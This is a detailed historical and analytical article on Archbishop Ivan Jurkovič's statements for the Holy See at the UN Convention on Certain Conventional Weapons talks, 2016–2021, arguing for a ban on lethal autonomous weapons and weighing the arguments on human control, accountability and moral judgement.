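# Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič and the Holy See's case against lethal autonomous weapons, 2016–2021

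## Who Jurkovič is and where he spoke

Ivan Jurkovič is a Slovenian archbishop and a career diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. From 2016 to 2021 he spoke for it at the United Nations in Geneva, where he asked states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Vatican raised the subject both before and after his time in Geneva. While he was there, the talks moved from informal discussions to a formal expert group.

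Jurkovič was born in 1952 near Kočevje in southern Slovenia and became a priest of the Archdiocese of Ljubljana in 1977. He joined the papal diplomatic service in 1984, after four years at the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy, where the Vatican trains its diplomats. The biography in UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2016) lists junior postings in South Korea, Colombia and Russia, then five years at the Secretariat of State in the Vatican. In 2001 he became an archbishop and a nuncio, the pope's ambassador to a state. He served first in Belarus, then in Ukraine from 2004 and Russia from 2011. The Canadian bishops' conference notice *Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic Appointed as Apostolic Nuncio to Canada* (2021) adds Uzbekistan, which he covered alongside Russia. When he came to Geneva, he had a doctorate in canon law and had spent some fifteen years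 in post-Soviet capitals.

Pope Francis named Jurkovič Permanent Observer, the Holy See's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, on 13 February 2016, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Rinunce e nomine* (2016). The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021), dated 5 June 2021, announced that the pope had appointed him nuncio to Canada. He still held that post in November 2026, when *Canada's new Ukrainian Catholic archbishop sees evangelization, family, youth as top priorities* (Christian, 2026) listed him among the clergy at an enthronement in Winnipeg. Jurkovič is Slovenian, as reported in the Slovenian news agency STA's *Slovenian appointed Vatican's observer to UN* (2016). His nationality can be mistaken because an archbishop without a diocese carries the title of an extinct one, and his, Krbava, is in present-day Croatia.

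### An observer at the UN, a party to the weapons convention

The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the UN since 6 April 1964. The General Assembly's 2004 resolution *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* spelled out what that status allows. The Holy See's delegates may join the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate documents directly. They go on the speakers' list after the last member state, and they may not vote or put forward candidates.

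Those limits apply in the General Assembly, but the talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a treaty to which the Holy See is a full party. In its declaration on joining the convention's fifth protocol, the Holy See (2005) recalled that it had acceded to the convention and the first four protocols on 16 June 1997. Its report on mines and booby-traps, *Reporting Formats for Article 13 paragraph 4 and Article 11 paragraph 2* (2006), lists it as the "High Contracting Party". Jurkovič's title of Permanent Observer is therefore a little misleading here, since in these meetings he had the same standing as the delegate of France or Pakistan.

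Most of the convention's rules about weapons are in its protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons or mines and booby-traps. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Campaigners for a ban favor Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, as a precedent because it came before armies widely used such lasers. States adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*.

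CCW parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, where they usually make larger decisions such as adopting a new protocol or creating a new working body. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if no party objects. To ban autonomous weapons, the parties must first agree to negotiate and then agree on the text. One objection at either stage is enough to block a ban, and the states developing the weapons are among those that can object. The Holy See can object too, but that power does little to help it get a new rule adopted.

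One argument for consensus is that a rule the big military powers have accepted will apply to the armies most likely to use the weapon. The history of cluster munitions shows the trade-off. In November 2005 Jurkovič's predecessor, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, appealed to the CCW parties for a moratorium on sub-munitions and a mandate to study them; his speech appears beneath the Holy See declaration of that year. The CCW never produced a ban. A group of states negotiated one outside it in 2008, and the Holy See joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

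The parties to the CCW adopted their first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016, where participants could exchange views but not negotiate. The review conference of December 2016 then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to all CCW parties, and diplomats do much of the talking. It also works by consensus, and the parties must still approve its recommendations.

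### Autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control"

States have not agreed on an exact definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. The Belgian philosopher of science Dominique Lambert starts from this definition in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a volume of essays and Vatican documents edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi.

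A munition falls inside the definition if it circles over an area, searches for the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle and strikes whatever matches. A commander chose the area and the moment of launch, but nobody chose the particular vehicle. An armed drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is outside the definition, even if the pilot is on another continent. Tomasi told the CCW parties in November 2013 that drones and autonomous weapons were distinct, though they raised many of the same worries.

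The phrase "meaningful human control" came to dominate the debate. The British NGO Article 36 coined it, originally as "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and explained it in a background paper for the CCW's expert meeting of April 2016. The idea rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control. The required level of control must be higher than in that second case, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for that level.

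Article 36 then listed what control would need. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its user. The user needs accurate information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings. Someone must make a timely judgement and have a chance to intervene if the weapon runs for long, and there must be a structure for accountability. In equally complex surroundings, control shrinks as the area and duration of the operation grow. The heat-seeking munition above might meet these requirements if it searches one stretch of desert for ten minutes, after a commander has checked for civilians. It would almost certainly not meet them if it searched a province for a week, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's information would go out of date.

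The legal argument behind this is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, addresses human beings and requires them to judge, for each "attack", whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. On this view, a machine only carries out a process that a commander has already judged lawful; it never applies the law itself. The campaign group Article 36 feared that autonomy would encourage states to stretch "attack" to cover a whole campaign, so that one judgement at the start would license hundreds of strikes.

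Critics call the phrase "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as open until states define them, and that it had always offered the phrase to structure the debate rather than settle it. That answer is fair, but it also means that two governments can both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about every actual weapon.

### What Tomasi left behind

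Tomasi had represented the Holy See in Geneva since 2003, and he handed over a nearly complete case. It began with his speech of 14 November 2013, which supported the proposal for a mandate. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) said he meant to talk mainly about drones. He asked who answers for violations when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and whether low risk to one side makes war more attractive. He spoke only briefly about automation, arguing that a pre-programmed system relies on its programming and has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong, so states should treat any trend towards automated warfare with great caution.

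Tomasi turned to autonomous weapons in earnest at the first expert meeting, on 13 May 2014. In the speech, which Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* reproduces, he said that decisions over life and death require compassion and insight, qualities that are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He granted that people apply them imperfectly in the heat of war, but held that soldiers have an inborn aversion to killing, which sometimes shows itself as mercy.

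Tomasi's speech combines two arguments of unequal strength. The first is that machines cannot obey the law of war, because telling a combatant from a civilian, or weighing military gain against suffering, takes human judgement. Better machines could weaken that argument. The second is that obeying the law would not be enough. Even if engineers built an "ethical governor", software that keeps a weapon within the law, Tomasi said the basic fault would remain, because no human being would take a meaningful part in the decision to kill. No test result can refute this second argument, but it will not persuade anyone who judges weapons by the harm they do and would accept a machine that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

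Tomasi also warned of proliferation and an "accountability vacuum", and he cited the blinding-laser protocol as a reason to act early. He did not explicitly call for a ban until April 2015, when he told the second expert meeting that it would be wise to prohibit systems that are lethal and escape effective human control. Vatican Radio published the address.

The longer paper he announced in the same address is dated 16 April 2015 and carries the name of the Holy See's mission. The mission defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, adopting behaviour that its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. This definition is narrower than the American one and might well exclude the heat-seeking munition. But the mission did not limit its proposed ban to weapons that met the definition. It wanted to prohibit lethal capacity combined with a possible loss of effective control, which it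 said could cover weapons that are automatic or only partly autonomous. A government could not escape such a ban by calling its weapon "automated", though it could still dispute what effective control means.

Much of the paper concerns judgement. Drawing on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the mission described prudence as the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases, and compared the soldier's task with a judge's. A judge has to fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between norms and sometimes depart from the letter of a rule to keep its spirit. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules for the right reasons. It also addressed the objection that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit atrocities that a machine would not. It replied that a soldier with serious training in the law and in human values can make war less barbarous. This is the weakest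 step in the paper, because it compares the machine with well-trained soldiers when the objection is about frightened or vengeful ones.

The mission rested its call for a ban on three risks, to each of which it gave an ungainly name:

- "Deresponsabilization", or lost responsibility. After an unlawful killing, those who deployed the machine can blame a bug, a design fault or scrambled communications.
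- Dehumanization. With no person present there is no room for compassion, or for the encounters from which reconciliation sometimes starts.
- "Depolitization", or loss of political control. Leaders who are dazzled by fast machines, and outrun by them, may end up deciding only that they will no longer decide.

On the first risk, the mission was more careful than Tomasi had been a year earlier, when he said that the vacuum makes it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. In its paper, the mission conceded that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the machine into action, quoting the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. But it argued that this authority will find it easy to deny its part. Stricter liability for commanders might partly solve this problem without a ban, but it would not address the other two risks.

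### Whose position it was

As a nuncio, Jurkovič delivered the Holy See's position. He was appointed in mid-February 2016 and presented his letter of nomination in April. The mission's working paper in favour of a ban is dated 7 April, and he spoke at the third expert meeting on 11 April. He can hardly have developed the case from scratch in eight weeks, and he did not need to, because the mission had called for a prohibition the year before.

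The form of the texts also suggests that they express the Holy See's position more than Jurkovič's own. In the volume that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi edited, the papers of 2015 and 2016 appear under the mission's name, and only the speeches appear under an ambassador's. Two members of the mission's staff, Fr. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, wrote the editorial. Jurkovič opens his first speech by expressing the satisfaction of "the Holy See Delegation", much as Tomasi had spoken for "my Delegation". Drafts of the speeches or interviews might show which phrases were his own. His interview with Schratz (2024), *How an 'attractive appointment' in Canada turned into an 'intimidating assignment'*, ranges from Canada's residential-school crisis to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Geneva statements are good evidence of what the Holy See wanted from other states between 2016 and 2021,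 but they show very little about Jurkovič's private opinion of autonomous weapons beyond his willingness to make the case in public.

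## 2016: a working paper and two speeches for a ban

The first text Jurkovič presented in Geneva was a short paper by his mission, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, dated 7 April 2016. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired that spring's expert meeting, had invited governments to send their views beforehand. Canada, France, Japan, Switzerland and the Holy See did so, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban. The timing mattered because the experts now had a mandate to recommend a next step to the review conference in December.

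### The test for human control

The working paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify a target, select it and trigger action on it without human supervision. This is close to the American definition and much wider than the mission's 2015 definition, which covered only machines that innovate. Under the new definition, a weapon can be autonomous without being able to learn or reprogram itself, though that ability marks a higher level of autonomy. The definition clearly covers the heat-seeking munition, which the 2015 one might have excluded.

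The mission then measured autonomy in three ways and drew from them the conditions under which human control is "significant":

- Supervision, by degree and duration. A person must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- Predictability. The user must know all the ways in which the machine could behave. For an unarmed robot, at least, the mission accepted that nobody may know which of them will come next.
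- Environment. The user must know its boundaries, the people and goods inside it, and all the events likely to happen there.

Control is significant only if all three conditions hold. An armed robot that nobody supervises, or whose user does not fully know its surroundings, is "likely to pose serious problems" of law or ethics. The mission did not say that every such robot should be illegal, so it is unclear whether failing to meet all three conditions is enough for a ban.

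The mission's own example is an unarmed robot that enters a nuclear power plant to repair equipment. The plant has a well-marked perimeter, but the robot can reprogram itself, so nobody can list what it might do. It fails on predictability, and neither the perimeter nor an off switch can make up for that. The mission conceded that repair and rescue machines need some freedom, as long as they do nothing "that we condemn or dread". That is a looser standard than the test, since an engineer who can't predict everything a robot will do might still be able to guarantee that it never opens a certain valve. According to the *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), one speaker at the ICRC's own expert meeting in March had suggested much the same for weapons, that the machine be allowed to do anything except a few forbidden things.

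The mission did not apply the test to any real weapon, but two that speakers described at the ICRC meeting can illustrate it. The judgments about them here are not the mission's. C-RAM defends military bases by automatically finding, tracking and firing on incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A commander decides when to activate it, supervises it and can shut it down at any moment. Its task is narrow, so its behaviour is largely predictable. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flight paths and uses them to calculate where it may fire. The speaker who presented it said there had been no reports of collateral damage in eleven years.

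Strictly, even C-RAM fails the test, because no one at a base can know everything in the sky above it. Participants also asked whether such fast systems leave a person enough time to step in. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Diego Mauri reads the test as also covering supervised machines if they are so fast that no human reaction could have any effect.

The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a sea mine containing a torpedo, does much worse. It is tethered to the seabed, compares whatever passes with stored submarine signatures, and launches the torpedo at a match. Its behaviour is simple enough to predict, but it fails on supervision because nobody can communicate with it once it is in place. It also fails on environment because it may stay active for weeks while the traffic around it changes.

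Read literally, the test excludes almost every existing weapon that picks its own targets. The MU90 torpedo hunts submarines with its own sensors after launch, without a supervisor. Trophy, which shoots down rockets fired at an armoured vehicle, stays switched on for a whole journey through terrain that its crew cannot fully know. The problem is the absolute demand for an environment that is "perfectly circumscribed and known". Article 36's list of requirements for control is easier to meet because accuracy and reliability are matters of degree.

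Some participants at the ICRC meeting thought a definition was too broad for regulation if it included weapons that states regard as lawful. Another replied that studying those weapons would show which limits keep them lawful. In Geneva the United Kingdom wanted existing highly automated weapons excluded, and reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a system that could understand what a commander intends. Ray Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, objected that some states were choosing definitions so futuristic that they would never cover a weapon those states might build.

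The mission probably did not want to outlaw sea mines and missile shields. In the volume's 2017 editorial, the mission's staff proposed considering a ban on the research and development of "innovative" armed robots that operate without any human supervision, and said they did not oppose systems that a person still supervises. That ban would cover far fewer weapons than the test. The two are consistent if the test describes good control and the ban covers machines under no human control, but a treaty would then still need a rule for everything in between, including most of the weapons that governments argue about.

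### Can a machine judge proportionality?

The mission argued that no machine can properly apply the rule of proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It was willing to suppose that a machine might learn to tell combatants from civilians, but said that proportionality involves "unquantifiable concepts". Destroying a bridge, for example, may be worth a great deal if an enemy column is about to cross it and very little if there is another bridge a mile upstream, and no formula converts either value into a number of civilian lives. A speaker at the ICRC meeting also thought that this balancing of different values seemed to need human judgement.

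One answer is that the commander judges before launch and the machine only carries out the decision. As with the heat-seeking munition, this works only while the commander's information stays current. The third condition of the mission's test helps here, though "perfectly" is too strict a standard. If the commander knows who is in the area and what is likely to happen there, the judgement should still be good when the weapon fires.

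The other answer is that machines may do less harm than soldiers. The United States told the April meeting that autonomy could bring greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel spoke of humanitarian advantages. The ICRC meeting had discussed the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. A speaker pointed out that a machine could wait longer for signs of hostility before firing, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it.

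Opponents had little evidence to set against this. In *Out from the shadows*, Acheson (2016) cited a letter to *The New Yorker* in which a retired US Air Force Reserve captain criticised automated warfare for its false sense of precision. The working paper gives a better reply, that fascination with a robot's performance can hide its limits. A weapon may hit exactly what it aims at and still have chosen the wrong target, or it may kill too many civilians in hitting a lawful one.

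That reply would no longer hold if machines came to choose their targets better than soldiers do. Mauri calls such technological objections temporary, because they no longer apply once machines perform about as well as people. The mission meant that no future machine could make the judgement either, which is a stronger claim. It offered little support for this, mainly a comparison with replacing a judge in court with a machine.

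### Arms races, hackers and easier wars

Much of the working paper is about relations between states. The mission predicted an arms race that would be unusually unstable because computing improves so fast. Rivals can keep a balance for a while when a technology improves slowly, but the mission expected any balance in this race to break soon, and each side to hurry to exploit the latest advance before the other. It cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The 2017 editorial added that such a race would take money from health and education and widen the gap between rich and poor nations.

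Some strategists see advanced weapons as a source of stability. Eneken Tikk-Ringas, one of the invited experts in April, told the meeting that they are an important part of military deterrence. The mission answered that the "balance of nuclear terror" had shown its limits, but gave little argument for this. Another expert, Jayantha Dhanapala, gave more support to the case for a ban, saying that past prohibitions had helped to prevent arms races. But a ban can only do that if rivals trust each other to keep it, and the working paper does not discuss verification. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may look exactly like one that does not, because the two may differ only in their software.

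The mission's warning about hackers and terrorists has a similar weakness. The mission said that complex systems are open to attack and that states cannot risk letting malicious groups take over such destructive machines. Remotely piloted weapons carry the same risk, and they may be easier to disrupt because they depend on a radio link. Speakers at the ICRC meeting named jammed communications as one reason armies want autonomy. A treaty between states would also do little to stop a group from converting civilian robots into weapons, which one speaker at the meeting thought easily conceivable. It would bring a modest gain by leaving fewer military systems to steal or hijack.

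The mission also feared that a build-up of robotic arms would become an incitement to war. In the 2017 editorial, its staff responded to the objection that a government has a duty to spare its soldiers' lives if it can, and that robots would do so. They doubted that robots would ever fight only robots, because in war each side looks for the other's weak point, and that is always human life, especially civilian life. They added that a government can explain the loss of a robot to its public much more easily than the loss of a soldier. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich had similarly said at the April meeting that the threshold for going to war may fall if leaders think their own forces run little risk.

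This argument counts equally against cruise missiles and piloted drones, and Tomasi had first raised it about drones. Autonomy adds a concern about scale, though. A piloted drone needs a crew, so the number of trained people limits the size of the force. Armies want autonomous systems partly because they need fewer people. If one officer can send out a hundred machines, a government can fight a larger war with little public sacrifice. The mission did not put it this way, but its argument is stronger if it rests on scale as well as distance.

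The mission wrote that one nation can hardly trust another that can watch it constantly and strike it at no risk, and that people who already fear nuclear war would also have to fear machines deciding whether they live. It called instead for an "ethics of brotherhood" between nations. It argued that sophisticated arms had not protected anyone against terrorists who use crude methods and are ready to die, so autonomous weapons would bring only "false security". It said that justice, respect for minorities, political participation and development would defeat terrorism.

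Iron Dome is an awkward case for this claim. It intercepts short-range rockets, often crude ones, and a speaker at the ICRC meeting put its success rate at almost 90 per cent. People living under those rockets would not call the protection false. The mission can still argue that interceptors do not end a conflict, and its paper refers to a "lasting solution". But no weapon provides one, so this argument supports putting less faith in weapons generally and gives little reason to ban this kind in particular.

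### The speech of 11 April

Jurkovič presented the paper on the first day of the expert meeting, in a speech that reused much of its wording. He added a historical argument that states had usually regulated or banned weapons only after grave human tragedies, citing nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Because late responses allow immense human suffering, he argued, prevention was the only way out of a cycle in which military technology advances and the law tries to catch up.

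The United Kingdom replied the next day that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Italy and Switzerland also called a ban premature. Egypt asked why it was hard to ban these weapons before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet. The Norwegian lawyer Gro Nystuen told the meeting that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, which weakens the British objection.

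The precedent of blinding lasers also supports Jurkovič's case, up to a point. Two decades after the ban, the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) welcomed the absence of any confirmed use. But a blinding laser is one kind of device with one cruel effect, whereas autonomy is a feature engineers can add to torpedoes, drones or missile shields, and armies have far more to lose by giving it up.

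The scope of the ban Jurkovič wanted is not entirely clear. Near the beginning he proposed collective action to prohibit the "development and use" of the weapons. Near the end he said that states must be "cautious about the research and development" of them, and then immediately asked the CCW for a courageous decision to prohibit them. But a government cannot be cautious about developing something it has agreed not to develop. The working paper closes in the same way, so he did not misspeak. The mission had been blunter in 2015, when it envisaged asking for a ban on the research too. It may not have wanted to condemn all the research because much of it also serves civilian robots, such as those that repair power plants.

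Mauri's more basic criticism is that the speech is about when states may go to war, which international law treats separately from how they may fight. It therefore leaves aside the problem peculiar to these weapons, a machine using force against a specific person. The criticism is fair to the speech, which gives the decision over life and death half a sentence, introduced by "besides the fact that". It is less fair to the working paper, which includes the control test and the argument about proportionality, both of which Jurkovič left out of his summary. Delegates who listened to him without reading the paper heard mostly arguments that also apply to many other advanced weapons.

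By the end of the week, Wareham counted fourteen states in favour of a ban, including the Holy See. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua had joined during the meeting. The experts agreed by consensus only to recommend that the review conference "may decide to establish" the GGE, which would look for "possible recommendations on options". The topics they listed for it included an arms race, the threshold for armed conflict, proliferation to armed groups and cyber risks. Nearly all of these appear in the mission's paper, but other governments and experts had raised them too, so the overlap does not prove that the paper had any influence.

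The recommendation used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", a compromise between "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) reports that a Russian delegate warned that Russia might leave the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* reports that the United States thought a formal group premature at the preparatory meeting around the start of September.

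### The review conference in December

Jurkovič spoke again on 12 December, when the Fifth Review Conference opened. Vatican Radio (2016) published the text. He discussed autonomous weapons last, after incendiary weapons and the use of explosives in populated areas. He cited a UN figure that civilians made up as many as 92 per cent of those killed or injured by explosive weapons in such areas in 2015. With so many victims, he told the parties, there was "no room for weak decisions and compromises".

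His passage on autonomous weapons was short, but it addressed the individual act of killing more directly than the April speech had. He objected to the lack of meaningful human involvement in selecting and attacking targets, and said that life-and-death decisions require moral reasoning for which human beings are uniquely suited and accountable. He urged the conference to create the GGE, which he called "the least that the CCW can do", and to give it enough time and resources for "honest negotiations". He maintained that prevention and prohibition were the best option.

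On 16 December the parties created the group. It was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and report to that year's meeting of the parties, although in April there had been wide support for about six weeks of meetings over two years. The parties kept the April recommendations as the group's terms of reference, so it could explore options but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016) criticized the conference for taking "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before it.

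By then, more states had joined the Holy See in supporting a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) put the number at nineteen, after Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined. China said for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument. The campaign also noted that earlier expert groups had led to negotiations on new protocols, which was the best reason to welcome such a weak mandate. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) still cites the decision as the basis of the group's work. The parties had planned a first session for April or August 2017, depending on funding, but the group did not meet until November.

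## 2017 to March 2019: responsibility, moral judgement and public conscience

The GGE opened on 13 November 2017. Over the next sixteen months the Holy See's statements shifted from relations between states, the main subject of the April 2016 speech, towards the act of killing. Mauri, a legal scholar who took part in the Holy See's delegation to the GGE, quotes from the statements of November 2017 and March 2019, which were missing from the UN's website when he wrote about them.

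### Five statements

At the first meeting, Jurkovič warned against giving robots an "electronic personality", a legal status like a person's. The idea comes from civilian robotics. In the volume edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, Dominique Lambert describes it as a legal fiction that ties a robot to a fund for compensating people it injures. Jurkovič objected that a machine is only a set of circuits and cannot be morally responsible, so treating it as a person would damage the foundation of law. He added that to a machine a human being is "only a datum, a set of numbers among others".

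On 9 April 2018 Jurkovič spoke for a little over four minutes, according to the log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2018). The Catholic news site Crux quotes much of the speech. He asked for "traceability", meaning that investigators can accurately identify who is responsible for a use of force. He also argued that no one can program a machine to understand a situation and apply the right principle to it, such as the principle of double effect.

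Catholic moralists use the doctrine of double effect to judge acts that have both a good and a bad result. In its usual form, it permits such an act if it is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good is great enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that people next door will die, may meet these conditions. A pilot who bombs the houses to frighten the workers does not, even if the same number of people die. The two pilots differ in what they intend, and a machine arguably intends nothing. One answer is that the relevant intention belongs to the commander who launched the machine.

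The August 2018 statement added the Martens Clause, which protects people in war where no specific rule applies. It called the clause a "crucial regulating compass" for the talks and noted that it appears in the CCW's preamble. Jurkovič may not have delivered the statement. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the Holy See as speaking on 27 and 31 August, and identifies the speaker only as "Mr." It also lists "Mr." for the 9 April speech, which Jurkovič gave, so the entry does not rule him out. The quoted passage probably dates from 27 August, because it refers to a "common understanding" of the weapons, a phrase in that day's agenda item.

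On 22 November 2018 Jurkovič addressed the annual meeting of the CCW parties. Catholic World Report's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him as saying that "now is the time" to prevent the weapons from being used in future wars. He needed to persuade governments that had shown little interest in a ban. Pytlak's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2* (2018) reports that in April the United States opposed negotiating even a political declaration and Russia questioned whether the talks were worth continuing.

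Jurkovič urged the parties to the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons, as the convention had prohibited other weapons. Glatz, in *Vatican official*, illustrates this with the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but states negotiated both outside the CCW. The CCW's own ban on blinding lasers is a better example. Jurkovič also wanted people to remain at the heart of decisions to use "injurious or lethal force", which covers more than lethal weapons. Lambert had similarly warned against letting unpredictable robots use tasers or tear gas in policing.

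Jurkovič's speech of 26 March 2019 brought these themes together. According to CatholicPhilly (2019), he said that removing human agency was a problem both for ethics and for the foundation of law, including international humanitarian law. His reason, which Mauri quotes, was that legal systems recognize the human person as someone whom a court can punish for wrongdoing and require to repair the damage.

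### Where the wording came from

Much of Jurkovič's April 2018 speech had already appeared in the editorial that Abi Ghanem and Saldi, of the mission's staff, wrote for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's 2017 volume. He repeated almost word for word their recommendation of "a culture of dialogue and cooperation" rather than an arms race, and their warning about a world that leaves machines to manage questions about people's lives "rigidly or randomly". He also borrowed their line, which Pytlak quotes, that delegating power to these systems leads to contempt for what is unique to human beings.

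The editorial had itself drawn heavily on Lambert's essays. He wrote that the idea of a moral war waged by machines is "perhaps a lure", an illusion that conceals a loss of confidence in people. The staff dropped "perhaps". In the speech, the same idea "appears to hide a lure for dominance", which turns an illusion into a desire for power and makes the sentence hard to follow. Other phrases seem to have come directly from Lambert. The remark about circuits in November 2017 is closer to his essay than to the editorial, and so is the claim in April 2018 that judgement goes "well beyond the potentialities of algorithms".

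Lambert also addressed the GGE in person. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists him on the legal and ethical panel of 14 November, the day after Jurkovič spoke, and he was on another panel on 12 April 2018. The similar reasoning that delegates heard from the ambassador and the invited professor did not amount to two independent opinions. Lambert's essays are useful alongside the speeches because they give reasons that a four-minute statement leaves out. They also make concessions that Jurkovič did not repeat.

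### Who answers for the killing?

The argument from responsibility is that law depends on people who can answer for what they do, which a machine cannot. When a machine chooses the target, everyone involved, from the programmer to the minister, can deny having made the choice. Jurkovič concluded in April 2018 that this dilution of responsibility leads to "a total lack of accountability" for violations and could gradually encourage war.

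One obvious objection is that the commander who launched the weapon and the company that made it remain liable. The mission had conceded in 2015 that whoever deploys the machine stays responsible, and Lambert agrees in principle, so the word "total" goes further than either position. Both worry about whether anyone will be held responsible in practice, and Lambert adds that defendants can stall a trial by demanding one expert report after another. If the weapon is part of a network of connected machines, it may be almost impossible to find the individuals responsible. He also sees something hypocritical in wanting to kill without seeming personally involved.

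Good records would solve part of this problem. A weapon that stores what its sensors detected and what its software did could give a court better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. But criminal law generally requires that a commander intended the unlawful killing or at least knew of the danger. If a learning system did something nobody could have foreseen, a court might know exactly what happened and still have no one to convict. The state could owe compensation, but paying it would not establish anyone's guilt. This difficulty is a reason to ban unpredictable weapons, which is roughly what the editorial proposed, but much less of a reason to ban a simple munition that homes in on heat.

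Governments that opposed a ban did not deny that people must remain responsible. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* (2018), the group noted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons. The dispute was over whether a person can be responsible for a machine's choice. Abi Ghanem and Saldi thought that no commander should have to accept the results of actions he would not in conscience have agreed to. They also asked who in the chain of command could overrule the machine, and whether junior soldiers would have to obey it.

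But an officer who fails to control his troops may already be liable for crimes he would never have approved. The Holy See can fairly reply that the soldier who committed the crime can also stand trial, whereas a machine cannot. Stricter liability would not satisfy the Holy See in any case, because its objection is not only legal. In New York in May 2025, it described human control over life and death as a moral responsibility as well as a question of legal accountability (Holy See, 2025).

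### Do machines only follow rules?

The argument from moral judgement starts from the mission's point in 2015 that applying the law sometimes means departing from its letter to keep its spirit. The second premise is that machines only follow rules, including any rules they have for inventing new ones, so they cannot properly make the legal and moral decision to kill.

The Holy See later softened the first premise. According to the editorial, such decisions often require "going beyond the rule". In the March 2019 passage Mauri quotes, the Holy See said they required "an interpretation of the rules". The later version is easier for a military lawyer to accept, since few armies want soldiers to set the laws of war aside. It is also an easier standard for a machine to meet, because software that cannot break a rule for a good reason might still be able to interpret one.

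A common objection is that soldiers often judge badly. On 27 August 2018 a lieutenant colonel from the US military academy at West Point told the GGE that autonomous systems would make decisions more accurately and faster than people. Acheson (2018), in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 7*, noted that few others there seemed to agree. Lambert relies on training, as the mission had in 2015, and says that a well-trained soldier can act as a "fuse" that cuts off the current of blind violence. Some soldiers do, but the freedom to spare an enemy also allows soldiers to shoot prisoners, and an army has to plan for both. Mauri adds that the law does not require anyone to spare a lawful target, so the appeal to mercy has moral but not legal force.

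Lambert is also more cautious than Jurkovič about dilemmas. Jurkovič said a machine would be "ineffective" when it faced one. Lambert says only that a machine generally does no better than a person, because neither has an automatic rule to follow. Lambert's argument gives no reason to expect better decisions from people, but it may be a reason to want a person there who can explain the choice and take the blame for it.

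The second premise is harder to defend now, because large language models learn to answer moral questions from a vast number of examples, not from a list of rules written by programmers. Asked whether the protection given to military medics should extend to a driver who carries the wounded, such a model can produce an argument based on the purpose of the rule. Lambert anticipated part of this in 2017, when he asked where a learning machine would be trained, for how long, and by whose ethical standards. He also warned that a machine might treat whatever is common as right, citing systems that had picked up racist and warlike language. These are good questions about how well any learning weapon would judge, but they do not show that it could never judge.

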